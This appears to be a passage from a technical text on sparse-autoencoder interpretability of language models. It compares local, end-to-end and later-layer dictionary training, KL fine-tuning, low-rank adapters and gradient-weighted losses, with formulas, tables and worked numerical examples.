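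The nonlinear error is harder to identify. Engels and colleagues attribute it mainly to mistakes that the dictionary introduces in features it already has. To test this, they treated reconstructions as activations, so that they knew the true features, and added noise to either the dictionary's input or its output. Their estimate of the introduced error correlated strongly with the output noise (0.90) and only weakly with the input noise (0.14). A similar test on sums of random vectors didn't work, so the method depends on some structure that real dictionaries have.

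New dictionaries trained separately on the two parts differed only modestly. The dictionary for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. The gap should have been much wider if one part consisted of ordinary features and the other of pure noise, so each part is probably a mixture of the two.

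The nonlinear part of the error also affects the output. Engels and colleagues spliced reconstructions into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps reduced it slightly more. Missing features therefore can't be the only reason dictionary errors affect the output. A larger dictionary that learned all of them would still leave an error with about the same effect for its size, at least in this layer.

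### Can better encoding help?

An encoder computes which features are active and how strongly in a single step, so its result may be poor even when the dictionary contains the right directions. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the directions fixed and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that adds features one at a time and adjusts their strengths to reduce the remaining error. On each token, the search used exactly as many features as the original encoder.

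Gradient pursuit lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that it mainly corrected easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage. If so, most of the nonlinear error doesn't come from a weak encoder. It could come from slightly wrong directions, or from the limit on active features, which forces any encoder to leave something out when an activation contains more features than the limit allows. Gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of features, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain from a better search.

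Dictionaries for neighbouring parts of the model predicted the error somewhat better. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted half of the nonlinear error, but this figure overstates the method's success because that reconstruction is one of the terms in the error's definition. In an attribution graph, the predictions from neighbouring reconstructions could give error nodes some incoming arrows, tracing up to a tenth of what the dictionary missed back to earlier features.

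## What changes when a dictionary is trained on the model's output?

Dictionaries trained on squared error leave errors that change GPT-2's output more than errors of the same length in uniformly random directions. One remedy is to train the dictionary on the model's output instead. Braun and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in 2024 and cut the loss increase by more than half with the same number of active features. But the reconstructions no longer resembled the original activations very closely, and without an extra constraint, two training runs produced quite different features.

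### Three training losses

Let x be the activation at layer l, f the feature strengths and x̂ the reconstruction. Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of dictionary. The local dictionary has the standard loss:

L_local = ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖f‖₁

Here φ is the sparsity coefficient λ divided by the number of entries in x. The end-to-end dictionary has no term for the activation error. Its loss compares the spliced model's output distribution Q with the original distribution P:

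L_e2e = KL(Q, P) + φ‖f‖₁

The last kind, called the later-layer dictionary from here on, also has a penalty on squared error in the layers after the splice:

L_later = KL(Q, P) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

In this formula, L is the number of layers, aₖ is the original model's activation at layer k, âₖ is the spliced model's, and β sets the weight of the term. The sum runs from layer l + 1 to layer L − 1. It leaves out layer l, so the dictionary can drop parts of x that the later layers don't use.

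A dictionary can be trained on the model's output without a sparsity penalty. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses end-to-end dictionaries with TopK, so the KL divergence is the entire loss.

### One training step

A single step of end-to-end training goes as follows:

1. Splice the dictionary into the frozen model on a batch of text (16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in the GPT-2 experiments), and record P and Q. If the loss has the later-layer term, also record each aₖ and âₖ.
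2. Compute the loss and propagate its gradient backwards from the output, through the remaining layers to x̂, and then through the decoder and encoder.
3. Adjust the SAE's weights and leave the model's weights alone.

The gradient passes through the frozen layers, so they determine how training corrects the reconstruction even though they never change. For the divergence D(P‖Q), the gradient with respect to each token's score is Q(i) − P(i). In the toy case with three tokens, this is −0.2 for A and 0.1 for B and C, so the correction raises A's score and lowers the other two. Multiplying by the transposes of the output matrix W and the Jacobian J gives the gradient at the reconstruction:

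gradient at x̂ = Jᵀ Wᵀ (Q − P)

The squared error has the gradient 2(x̂ − x). For a small error e = x̂ − x, the gradient of the KL divergence is approximately Fe, where F is the sensitivity matrix, and the reverse divergence has nearly the same gradient. In the earlier example, the sensitivities were 0.005 and 0.8, error A was (2, 0), and error B was (0, 0.5). The squared error's gradient has length 4 for A and 1 for B, while the KL divergence's gradient has length 0.01 for A and 0.4 for B. So local training corrects A four times as strongly as B, and end-to-end training corrects B forty times as strongly as A.

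Attention also carries gradients back from later predictions to earlier tokens. If a bad reconstruction of one token spoils the prediction ten tokens later, end-to-end training can correct that reconstruction, whereas local training treats each token separately.

### The cost of training

Training a dictionary on the model's output is slower. On one A100 GPU, Braun and colleagues took 3 hours 45 minutes to train a local dictionary at layer 2 and 12 hours 24 minutes to train an end-to-end one. At layer 10, the times were 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes. Local training runs only the layers before the dictionary, while end-to-end training also runs the layers after it. Few of those remain at layer 10, so the gap is smaller there. Adding the later-layer term took only a few more minutes.

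One estimate is that end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training overall, but the difference can be much larger when training many dictionaries. Karvonen attributes a factor of 4 to the extra passes through the model and a factor of 2 to running the whole model instead of stopping at a middle layer. Researchers who train six local dictionaries at that layer can also reuse one set of activations for all of them, which saves another factor of 6. End-to-end training could then need up to 48 times as much computation to run the language model. Local training also benefits from shuffling activations from different texts, which end-to-end training rules out.

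### Fewer active features for the same loss

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries with 46,080 features on about 410 million tokens of web text. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.139 nats on their evaluation text. The table compares dictionaries for the residual stream before layer 6, first those with similar loss increases and then those with similar L0. Both comparisons use the same later-layer dictionary.

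| Comparison | Dictionary | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar loss | Local | 69.4 | 0.144 | 26,000 |
| | End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.145 | 22,000 |
| | Later-layer | 36.8 | 0.124 | 15,000 |
| Similar L0 | Local | 42.8 | 0.228 | 21,000 |
| | End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 | 25,000 |
| | Later-layer | 36.8 | 0.124 | 15,000 |

For about the same damage to the output, the local dictionary needs two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end one. At L0 values between 50 and 300, both kinds of output-trained dictionary raised the loss by less than 45 percent as much as the local kind did. Giving the local dictionary more features or twice as much training text made no noticeable difference, so its disadvantage isn't simply a lack of training. Results were similar at layers 2 and 10. At layer 10, for example, the local dictionary needed 163 active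 features for a loss increase that the end-to-end dictionary nearly matched with 62.

The evidence that output training needs a smaller dictionary is weaker. The end-to-end dictionary uses fewer features in total than the local one at similar loss, but more at similar L0. Only the later-layer dictionary has a clear advantage, and part of that advantage may come from the optimiser. Braun and colleagues found that larger gradients were associated with fewer surviving features, and that raising the learning rate reduced the number of surviving features for every kind of dictionary. The later-layer dictionary's gradients were 27 times as large as the local one's.

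Local dictionaries also had more features pointing in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.04 higher than in the later-layer dictionary and 0.166 higher than in the end-to-end one. Some of the local dictionary's extra features made fine distinctions between contexts. It had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "Directed by" and "killed by", while the later-layer dictionary's features for "by" covered a broad range of contexts. In one cluster of features that promote sentence openers such as "Moreover" and "However", 67 came from the local dictionary and 3 from the later-layer one. But the later-layer dictionary had many more features for the token that separates documents.

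The benefit of output training is less clear in larger models. When Karvonen trained TopK dictionaries with 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B, training on squared error alone did as well as full end-to-end training, or slightly better. Output training may matter less when a dictionary has enough active features to reconstruct most of the activation. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The GPT-2 dictionaries had an L1 penalty, and Karvonen's end-to-end training combined the KL divergence with the squared error at the dictionary's own layer, scaled to have equal weight. Karvonen also trained both methods on the same unshuffled text, which removes one of local training's usual advantages.

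### What happens to the activations?

The lower output error comes with a much higher activation error. Much of this is a matter of length. Braun and colleagues divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation and averaged the ratios over every position except the first:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | Later-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
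| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

A length ratio of 0.15 greatly lowers explained variance. Even if the reconstruction pointed in exactly the same direction as the activation, its squared error would be 0.85², or 72 percent of the activation's squared length. At the local dictionary's ratio of 0.91, the same calculation gives less than 1 percent.

The L1 penalty pushes the feature strengths down, which makes the reconstruction vector shorter. Local training limits this shrinkage because a shorter reconstruction has a larger squared error. End-to-end training limits it much less, because rescaling the reconstruction has little effect on the model's output. That small effect comes from what the later layers add to the residual stream, which probably explains why the shrinkage is worst at layer 10, where only two layers remain.

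The later-layer term penalises shrinkage because the residual stream carries the missing length into the later activations that the term compares. The effect is clearest at the first position, where the later-layer dictionary at layer 6 kept 99 percent of the massive activation's length and the end-to-end dictionary kept 11 percent. A missing length of thousands would dominate the squared error in every later layer that still had the massive activation. At layer 2, however, the later-layer dictionary kept only 14 percent, perhaps because the following layers can rebuild the massive activation. The term did less to prevent shrinkage at the other positions of layer 10, but Braun and colleagues also gave it only a fiftieth of the weight it had at layers 2 and 6.

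Shrinkage is only part of the difference. Both output-trained dictionaries also reconstructed the direction of the activation significantly worse than the local one did, though the dictionaries were matched on loss increase, so the local one had more active features. Normalising the activations before comparing them greatly increased the variance that the output-trained dictionaries explained, but the overall pattern was the same.

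A more worrying result is that the end-to-end dictionary left the spliced model's activations much further from the original's at every layer after the splice than the local dictionary did, even though the loss increases were almost equal. The later-layer dictionary's errors were larger than the local dictionary's at layer 6, but became extremely similar to them in the later layers.

### Why can the same output come from a different computation?

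Training a dictionary to match the model's output constrains only the end of the computation. The gradient of the KL term at x̂ contains the factor Q − P, so the term stops correcting the reconstruction once the two distributions agree at every position, even if x̂ is still far from x.

Suppose a model can predict "Paris" in two ways. One entry of the activation records that the phrase "the capital of France" has just appeared, and another records that "Paris" appeared earlier and is likely to be repeated. The next layer copies both entries forward, and the last layer adds them to get the score for "Paris". In some text the activation is (2, 0), so the prediction comes from the phrase alone. If a dictionary reconstructs the activation as (0, 2), the score is still 2 and the KL divergence between the outputs is zero, so end-to-end training does not correct the error.

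Yet a researcher using the dictionary would now wrongly conclude that the original model made its prediction by repeating an earlier word. Removing the repetition signal wouldn't change the original model's prediction, but it would ruin the spliced model's.

The later-layer term can penalize this mistake because the next layer still keeps the two entries separate. That layer's activation would be (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), which is a squared error of 8. The gradient of that error would push the reconstruction back towards the original.

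Penalizing errors at later layers also brings back part of the problem that end-to-end training was meant to solve. For a small error e, the penalty is proportional to the sum of ‖Jₖe‖² over the later layers, where Jₖ is the Jacobian from the dictionary's layer to layer k. Since the residual stream carries an error forward unless some layer cancels it, the penalty can be large even for an error that hardly affects the prediction. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may encourage features that matter less to the model. In their results at layers 6 and 10, the dictionary trained with this penalty was slightly less efficient than the purely end-to-end one but far more efficient than the local one.

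The extra term doesn't guarantee that the spliced model computes its output the way the original does, either. It makes the spliced model's activations close to the original's on ordinary text, but it doesn't test whether both models would respond the same way if a researcher changed those activations.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If many reconstructions produce the same output, training from different starting points should reach different ones. Braun and colleagues found this at layer 6. Two local dictionaries trained with different random seeds had similar features, as did two later-layer dictionaries, but two end-to-end dictionaries had quite different features. The seed made little difference to L0 or loss increase, so comparing only those scores would not have revealed that the end-to-end features differed.

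This is consistent with the finding that the most important features of some local dictionaries fail to recur. That finding came from TopK dictionaries and concerned only the top 50 features. The dictionaries here have an L1 penalty, which discourages the cancelling combinations that caused that problem, and the comparison covers all their features.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the same loss of agreement between runs in transcoders for their four-layer language model, so it isn't limited to GPT-2 or SAEs. They matched each feature in one run with the most similar feature in another and averaged the similarities. For per-layer transcoders, the average similarity was 0.81 when they were trained on activations and 0.44 when they were trained on the output. For cross-layer transcoders, it was 0.61 and 0.35.

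Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give such similarities, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. A simpler explanation for why end-to-end dictionaries vary is that their loss barely constrains directions that have little effect on the output. Until someone shows that two such dictionaries are both faithful to the original computation, their disagreement is a reason to distrust claims about individual features.

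### Is this just optimising the measure?

Researchers used the loss increase to judge dictionaries before anyone trained dictionaries on the model's output. Using it as a training target raises an objection based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise measures of that performance directly.

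This is a good reason to want a low output error, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about what we can infer from a low output error when the dictionary was trained to achieve it. A local dictionary isn't trained on output error, so a small loss increase is some evidence that it captured what the later layers use. An end-to-end dictionary is trained to keep that increase small. Getting the same score on new text shows that it hasn't merely memorised the training data, but it may have found another way to produce the same predictions.

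In GPT-2, for example, the end-to-end dictionary had far worse activations in the later layers at almost the same loss increase, and its features depended on the seed. Braun and colleagues added the later-layer term to reduce this risk. But that term makes the later activations a training target too, so low error there is also weaker evidence for the later-layer dictionary than for a local one. The later-layer dictionary's agreement between seeds is better evidence, since no part of the loss rewards it.

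### Do output-trained features have more effect?

If end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most in the model's computation, moving an activation along one of them should change the output a lot. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. They chose features that were active elsewhere in the data but not in the given text, added the features' directions to the activations at increasing lengths, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction. They compared three dictionaries with L0 values of about 30.

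All three kinds of features changed the output more than random directions did, and of the three, end-to-end features changed it least. Local features had more effect than later-layer features at short lengths, but the difference shrank as the lengths increased. For each kind of dictionary, features from sparser versions had more effect.

Lee and Heimersheim hadn't expected this. They suggest it happens because end-to-end features are more isotropic, meaning spread more evenly over all directions, and they point to the lower similarity between neighbouring features that Braun and colleagues had measured. The trace formula makes this plausible, because directions spread perfectly evenly would have only the average sensitivity, while local features are more likely to lie where activations vary and the model is more sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim note that this might be an undesirable side effect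 of end-to-end training, and that it is less clear how far it applies to later-layer dictionaries.

Shrinkage may be another reason. The end-to-end dictionary in this test produces reconstructions about 31 percent as long as the original activations. Adding a vector of a given length therefore changes a reconstruction's direction about three times as much as it changes the original's, and after normalisation, the next block responds mostly to the change in direction. So an end-to-end feature could have a strong effect in the spliced model, where it was trained, and a weak one in the original model, where Lee and Heimersheim tested it. Both explanations predict the order they found, with later-layer features in between.

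The test is a limited measure of importance. It adds features to texts where they were inactive, while training optimizes the combined effect of features that are active together. The researchers also point out that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison, because an end-to-end dictionary explains more of the model's performance at the same L0. Still, the result contradicts the simplest explanation for why end-to-end dictionaries do better, which is that each of their features influences the output more strongly.

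Olmo and colleagues used downstream effects in a different way that did produce more influential features. They changed the rule for choosing active features to consider gradients as well as feature strengths. At the same sparsity, splicing in the reconstructions preserved the model's performance better than with ordinary TopK dictionaries. They also found evidence that the features were better on average for steering the model. This suggests that taking the output into account doesn't inevitably produce weaker features.

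### Replacing several layers

The different-path problem takes another form when replacements for several layers are trained together, because they can learn to compensate for each other's errors, as the jointly trained transcoders did. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that adding a term called the bridging loss to the training loss prevents this in a much larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its adapters are sparse approximations of the model's layers. When they replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single one, the KL divergence was always lower than when they replaced every layer, so the adapters also worked alongside original layers. Without the bridging loss, the error in the hidden states stayed low, but the KL divergence after partial replacement rose substantially. Low error in the hidden states is not enough to show that a replacement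 for one layer works on its own.

### Training parts of the weights on the output

Bushnaq and colleagues also train on the output, but they constrain the computation by removing parts of the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A small network estimates each part's importance for each token, from 0 to 1. Removing a part with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, should not change the output. Training therefore runs the model with many combinations of unimportant parts weakened or removed, and penalises the KL divergence from the original output. It chooses some combinations at random and others by searching for those that change the output most.

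Because training tests removing parts separately as well as together, it rules out some false explanations that an ordinary output loss would allow. Suppose two parts cancel each other, so that removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not. Both parts have to count as important here, although a loss that tested only removing both would let them count as unimportant.

The method kept the hidden activations fairly close to the original model's without training on them. Their squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when Bushnaq and colleagues minimised it directly. But the method gives only limited protection against harmful combinations. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. A divergence that large means the supposedly unimportant parts can still severely distort the prediction,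 though the researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method to larger models, with much less encouraging results. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using two billion tokens and an average of 32 active parts. They then showed a language model judge four texts on which one part was active and one text on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The output-trained parts scored 37 percent on GPT-2, 20 percent on Gemma and 22 percent on Qwen, so the judge could hardly find a common theme in the two larger models. Parts from their own method, which learns from the matrix's output and from nearby activations, scored 68, 62 and 57 percent.

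Cao and colleagues argue that the final output gives too indirect a learning signal in a deep model, so training also needs a local signal. Their experiment supports this only weakly. Adding a local reconstruction loss to the output-trained method raised its scores to 43, 25 and 24 percent, still far below their method's scores. On Qwen, the overlap between the tokens that activated different parts even increased, from 0.18 to 0.24. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the way their method ties each part to an activation feature, or settings that suited the output-trained method less well. Cao and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, and they applied it to one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed nearly all of a small model's matrices together.

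## How much of the output error can a short correction remove?

In March 2025, Karvonen tested whether a dictionary needs compute-intensive end-to-end training from the start. He trained dictionaries on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last few percent of the training text. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the loss increase from splicing, and in most of his comparisons the result was at least as good as full end-to-end training.

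### Adding the KL divergence at the end

The last phase covers 25 million tokens. Karvonen splices the dictionary into the frozen model and trains it on

L = ½ ( MSE + α × KL ), with α = MSE / KL

He recomputes α for every batch and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a batch has an MSE of 40 and a KL divergence of 0.2 nats, then α is 40 / 0.2 = 200, the KL term is 200 × 0.2 = 40, and the loss is ½ × (40 + 40) = 40.

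The loss therefore always equals the MSE. But training must treat α as a constant when computing the gradient, since otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out. With α fixed at 200, lowering the KL divergence by 1 percent, to 0.198, lowers the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.002 = 0.2. Lowering the MSE by 1 percent, to 39.6, also lowers the loss by 0.2, so the same proportional improvement in either error has the same effect on the loss.

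A fixed weight would need tuning for each dictionary, because the MSE was 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and the normalisation. Rescaling also preserves the relative weight of the sparsity penalty. If the KL term added another 40 to the loss, a penalty that Karvonen had tuned against an MSE of 40 would have half the relative weight, and more features would become active. L0 still drifted a little in ReLU dictionaries, so he also adjusted the penalty during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski later scaled their KL term in the same way, while *ScopeSAE* describes a variant with a fixed weight of 0.1 that fine-tunes only the decoder.

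The MSE term in Karvonen's loss measures error at the dictionary's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues had penalised squared error only in later layers. Karvonen's term penalises any difference between the reconstruction and the activation, even in directions that hardly affect the output. When he fine-tuned on the KL divergence alone, the validation loss was virtually the same but the MSE was significantly worse.

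### How does it compare with full end-to-end training?

For this comparison, Karvonen trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The fine-tuned dictionaries were trained on squared error alone for the first 475 million. On Pythia-160M, with about 16,000 features and K = 80 of them active per token, fine-tuning did slightly better than full end-to-end training and took about half the time.

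On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen used dictionaries with about 65,000 features at four levels of sparsity. Fine-tuning matched or beat end-to-end training at K = 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at K = 20, where it had not finished converging. He suggests that very sparse dictionaries may need more text or a different learning rate in the last phase. The choice of features may also matter more when only 20 can be active, and 25 million tokens may be too few to revise it.

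At K = 160, training on squared error alone already matched end-to-end training, so matching it is an easy test. Fine-tuning still lowered the loss there, so end-to-end training had not reached the lowest loss possible for a dictionary of that size.

The time saved depends on the setup. The KL phase covers 5 percent of the tokens, so this schedule can save at most about 95 percent of the time. Karvonen estimates savings of over 90 percent for researchers who use the usual shortcuts of local training in the first phase, such as reusing activations. He didn't use them in this comparison, so it probably understates the advantage of fine-tuning.

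A reduction of 20 to 50 percent is modest if the goal is to account for what a layer does. In the earlier illustration of loss as training compute, splicing raised the loss from 2 to 2.24 nats, equivalent to training with 10 percent of the compute. Removing a fifth of that increase would raise the equivalent compute to 16 percent, and removing half would raise it to 31 percent. Although the loss fell, only some of the features' SAEBench scores improved, and others got worse.

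### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Two months before Karvonen, Chen, Engels and Tegmark had tried the reverse in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. They left the dictionary fixed and changed the language model around it. Their tool was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix W:

W x becomes W x + A B x

A has only r columns and B only r rows, so the correction has far fewer numbers than W. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and r = 64, the correction has 256,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in W. Chen and colleagues added such corrections to the attention and MLP weights and trained them to minimise the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the dictionary.

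They first tried this on Gemma Scope dictionaries, using 15 million tokens of text. The adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap. The percentage was higher for larger models and for dictionaries with fewer features, perhaps because the initial gap was larger. For these JumpReLU dictionaries, they adapted only the layers after the splice, because adapters in earlier layers could lower the loss by changing the activations so that more features turn on, which would give up sparsity. This can't happen with a TopK dictionary, which fixes the number of active features.

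Chen and colleagues also trained their own TopK dictionaries and compared the time needed to reach a given spliced loss:

| Model | Spliced loss (nats) | Local dictionary with adapters | End-to-end dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |
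| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 hours |

On Llama, the end-to-end dictionary eventually reached a lower loss than the adapters, and it may still have been converging after more than a week of training. The adapters are therefore faster to train, but their final result is not necessarily better.

Adapters helped most when several dictionaries replaced activations at once. With three Llama Scope dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B, adapters lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, below the loss with one dictionary and no adapters. With seven dictionaries, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

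Karvonen compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the dictionary did slightly better than adapting the whole model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the dictionary. But his adapters had a rank of 16, and Chen and colleagues had found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss, so adapting the whole model at a higher rank might have matched fine-tuning the dictionary.

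### Is it still the same model?

One objection to adapting the model is that the researcher is then no longer explaining the original one. Suppose a dictionary drops the feature that marks a text as French, which the original model read directly. The adapted layers could learn to infer the language from the features for individual French words, and the spliced model would predict French text well again. The lower loss would then be evidence about what the adapted layers can infer, because the dictionary would still lack the French feature.

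Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but they argue that splicing in a dictionary already alters it and that the adapters bring its output closer to the original's. They also found that the adapters moved activations after the splice slightly closer to the original model's, so the adapters don't seem to have lowered the loss by making the model compute its output in a very different way.

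This is a fair defence for someone who wants to run a model through its dictionary, but it gives less support to a claim to have explained the original model. The loss got worse on 37 percent of tokens, even though the average improved. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, splicing in a dictionary lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 49.3 to 44.2 percent, and the adapters raised it only to 45.8 percent.

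The adapters also change the model when the dictionary is absent. Without it, the adapted Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8 percent on the same questions, compared with 70.0 percent for the original model. The adapted 2B and 27B models scored slightly higher than their originals. These differences are small, with a standard error of about 0.4 points on most of the scores, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapters do no general harm.

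### Do the corrections remove the same error?

Karvonen noticed that very different corrections lowered the loss by similar amounts and that combining them gave little further improvement. He inferred that training on squared error leaves an easily corrected error that any of them can remove.

His most detailed test left the dictionary alone and passed its reconstruction through a small trainable map:

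y = x̂ + U V x̂

U and V are low-rank matrices, as in LoRA. He also tried a small two-layer network in place of U V. Either correction, used alone, gave about 60 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning the dictionary. When he added the correction to a dictionary he had already fine-tuned, the loss hardly changed.

Suppose splicing raises the loss by 0.10 nats and fine-tuning removes 0.04 of that. The map alone would then remove 0.024. If fine-tuning and the map corrected unrelated errors, they should remove about 0.064 together, but Karvonen's result corresponds to a total close to 0.04, which suggests that they correct a shared error.

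The lack of additivity with the linear map is weaker evidence than it seems. A reconstruction is a sum of the decoder's directions and a bias, so applying the map to the reconstruction is the same as applying it to each direction and to the bias. Fine-tuning the decoder can already make that change, so the map can add little to a well-tuned dictionary, whatever the errors were. The result with the two-layer network is better evidence because the network can make corrections that the decoder can't. Karvonen reports the same lack of additivity for LoRA adapters in the language model, but describes only the tests with the map and the network in detail.

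The 60 percent figure is more informative because the map receives only the reconstruction, so it can't restore information that the dictionary has lost. At most, it can use the remaining features to predict what is missing. The same limit applies to Chen and colleagues' adapters for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were all placed after the splice and still closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap. A good part of the loss increase must therefore come from information that survives in the reconstruction, but in a form the later layers use badly.

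The correction can also be very simple. Karvonen applied LoRA to the dictionary's own weights and found that a rank of 2 captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. At this rank, training can shift all roughly 65,000 directions in the decoder, but every shift must be a combination of the same two vectors. Chen and colleagues adapted only the first layer after the dictionary and got 88 percent of the improvement they got from adapting all the later layers.

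### What could the shared error be?

Shrinkage could be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be the main one. Karvonen's adapter experiments used a TopK dictionary, which has no penalty on feature strengths. In Gurnee's test on GPT-2, shortening whole activations hardly changed the output. Some features could still be too weak relative to others, which would change the direction of the reconstruction as well as its length.

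A poorly handled outlier direction would also need only a simple correction. Delisle and Tan tested a bypass that reduced the loss increase on Qwen-2.5-7B by an amount within the range of Karvonen's gains, but it did little on Gemma-2-2B, the model Karvonen used in most of his experiments. Massive activations could therefore account for much of the easily corrected error in Qwen but only a little of it in Gemma.

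Uneven sensitivity seems the more likely explanation. Ordinary training can leave small, consistent errors along the model's most sensitive directions, and a rank-2 change might correct many of them. This would work only if different tokens were sensitive in similar directions. The sensitivity matrix has low effective rank at each token, but that doesn't guarantee that tokens share the same directions. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the two vectors of the rank-2 correction with the model's most sensitive directions.

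During fine-tuning, the decoder changed more than the encoder in three of the four dictionaries Karvonen examined. This is a little more evidence that the encoder mostly selected suitable features and the decoder wrote them slightly wrongly. In the fourth, the smaller ReLU dictionary, the encoder changed more.

These results suggest that training on squared error learns most of what end-to-end training learns, and that a brief correction adds much of the rest. They don't establish that the shared error has one cause, because the gains would also overlap if the error came from several unrelated defects that every method could easily fix. The adapter experiments also used only one dictionary, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. And none of the corrections explains the 50 to 80 percent of the loss increase that remained after Karvonen's fine-tuning. That remainder may depend on features the dictionary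 lacks or can't activate within its sparsity limit.

### Weighting the activation error by gradients

All of these methods run the later layers at every training step, because the output error changes whenever the reconstruction does. An alternative that takes less compute is to calculate gradients once for the original activations and use them to decide which activation errors to weight more heavily.

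Olah, Templeton and colleagues proposed a loss of this kind in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Let g be the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation x, and dᵢ the direction of feature i. Their loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ + a × Σ |fᵢ (dᵢ · g)| + b × |(x − x̂) · g|

The coefficients a and b set the weights of the two new terms. Training would go as follows:

1. Run the language model on a text and record the activation x at each position.
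2. Propagate the loss back to the same layer and save g alongside x.
3. Train the dictionary on the saved pairs, computing all four terms without running the model again.

The first two terms are the usual ones. The third is the sum of the features' attributions, which are first-order estimates of how much each feature contributes to the loss. The gradient with respect to a feature's strength is dᵢ · g, so saving the single vector g is enough for every feature in the dictionary. Penalising the sum favours dictionaries in which only a few features affect the output at a time.

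The fourth term serves the same purpose as the KL divergence, and is the first-order estimate of how much the reconstruction error changes the loss. Take the two errors from the earlier example, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 0.5), and suppose g is (0.07, 0.9) on some token. A has a squared error of 4 and an estimated effect of 0.14 nats, while B has a squared error of 0.25 and an estimated effect of 0.45 nats. With b = 20, the first and fourth terms add up to 4 + 2.8 = 6.8 for A and 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 for B, so B now has the larger penalty.

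A single gradient can miss errors. The error (1.8, −0.14) has an estimated effect of 1.8 × 0.07 − 0.14 × 0.9 = 0, so the fourth term does not penalize it. Gradients differ between tokens, so it is hard for a dictionary's errors to avoid the penalty everywhere. Squaring the fourth term would tie it more closely to the KL divergence, since the average square of the estimated effect over the model's own predictions is eᵀFe. The proposed version uses the absolute value, so it only approximates this weighting. It also scores each position separately, so it misses errors at different tokens that reinforce one another.

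There is little evidence that the loss works. Anthropic's researchers tried it briefly on a one-layer transformer. The features looked about as good as ordinary ones at first glance, but the researchers didn't consider the test conclusive. Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients into the loss tended to be unstable and computationally intensive. The instability might come from the noise in single-token gradients.

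Their rule for choosing active features, which leaves squared error as the loss, ranks each feature by

fᵢ × ( 1 + β |dᵢ · g| )

and keeps the k highest. They set β to 100,000 because the gradients are small. A feature with a strength of 5 and a gradient product of 0.000001 scores 5.5, while one with a strength of 1 and a product of 0.0001 scores 11, so the weaker feature wins. The improvement in spliced loss over ordinary TopK was slight at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, but with 32 active features the rule reduced the share of dead features from 43 to 34 percent.

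The rule uses the gradient of the loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next, so it can't select features until that token is known. This makes the method hard to use for monitoring a model as it generates text, and could give the method a small unfair advantage when researchers measure the spliced loss.

Two methods with similar names use gradients for other purposes. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) aims to make the computation between two dictionaries sparse. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues) uses gradients to find the features that most influence the output.

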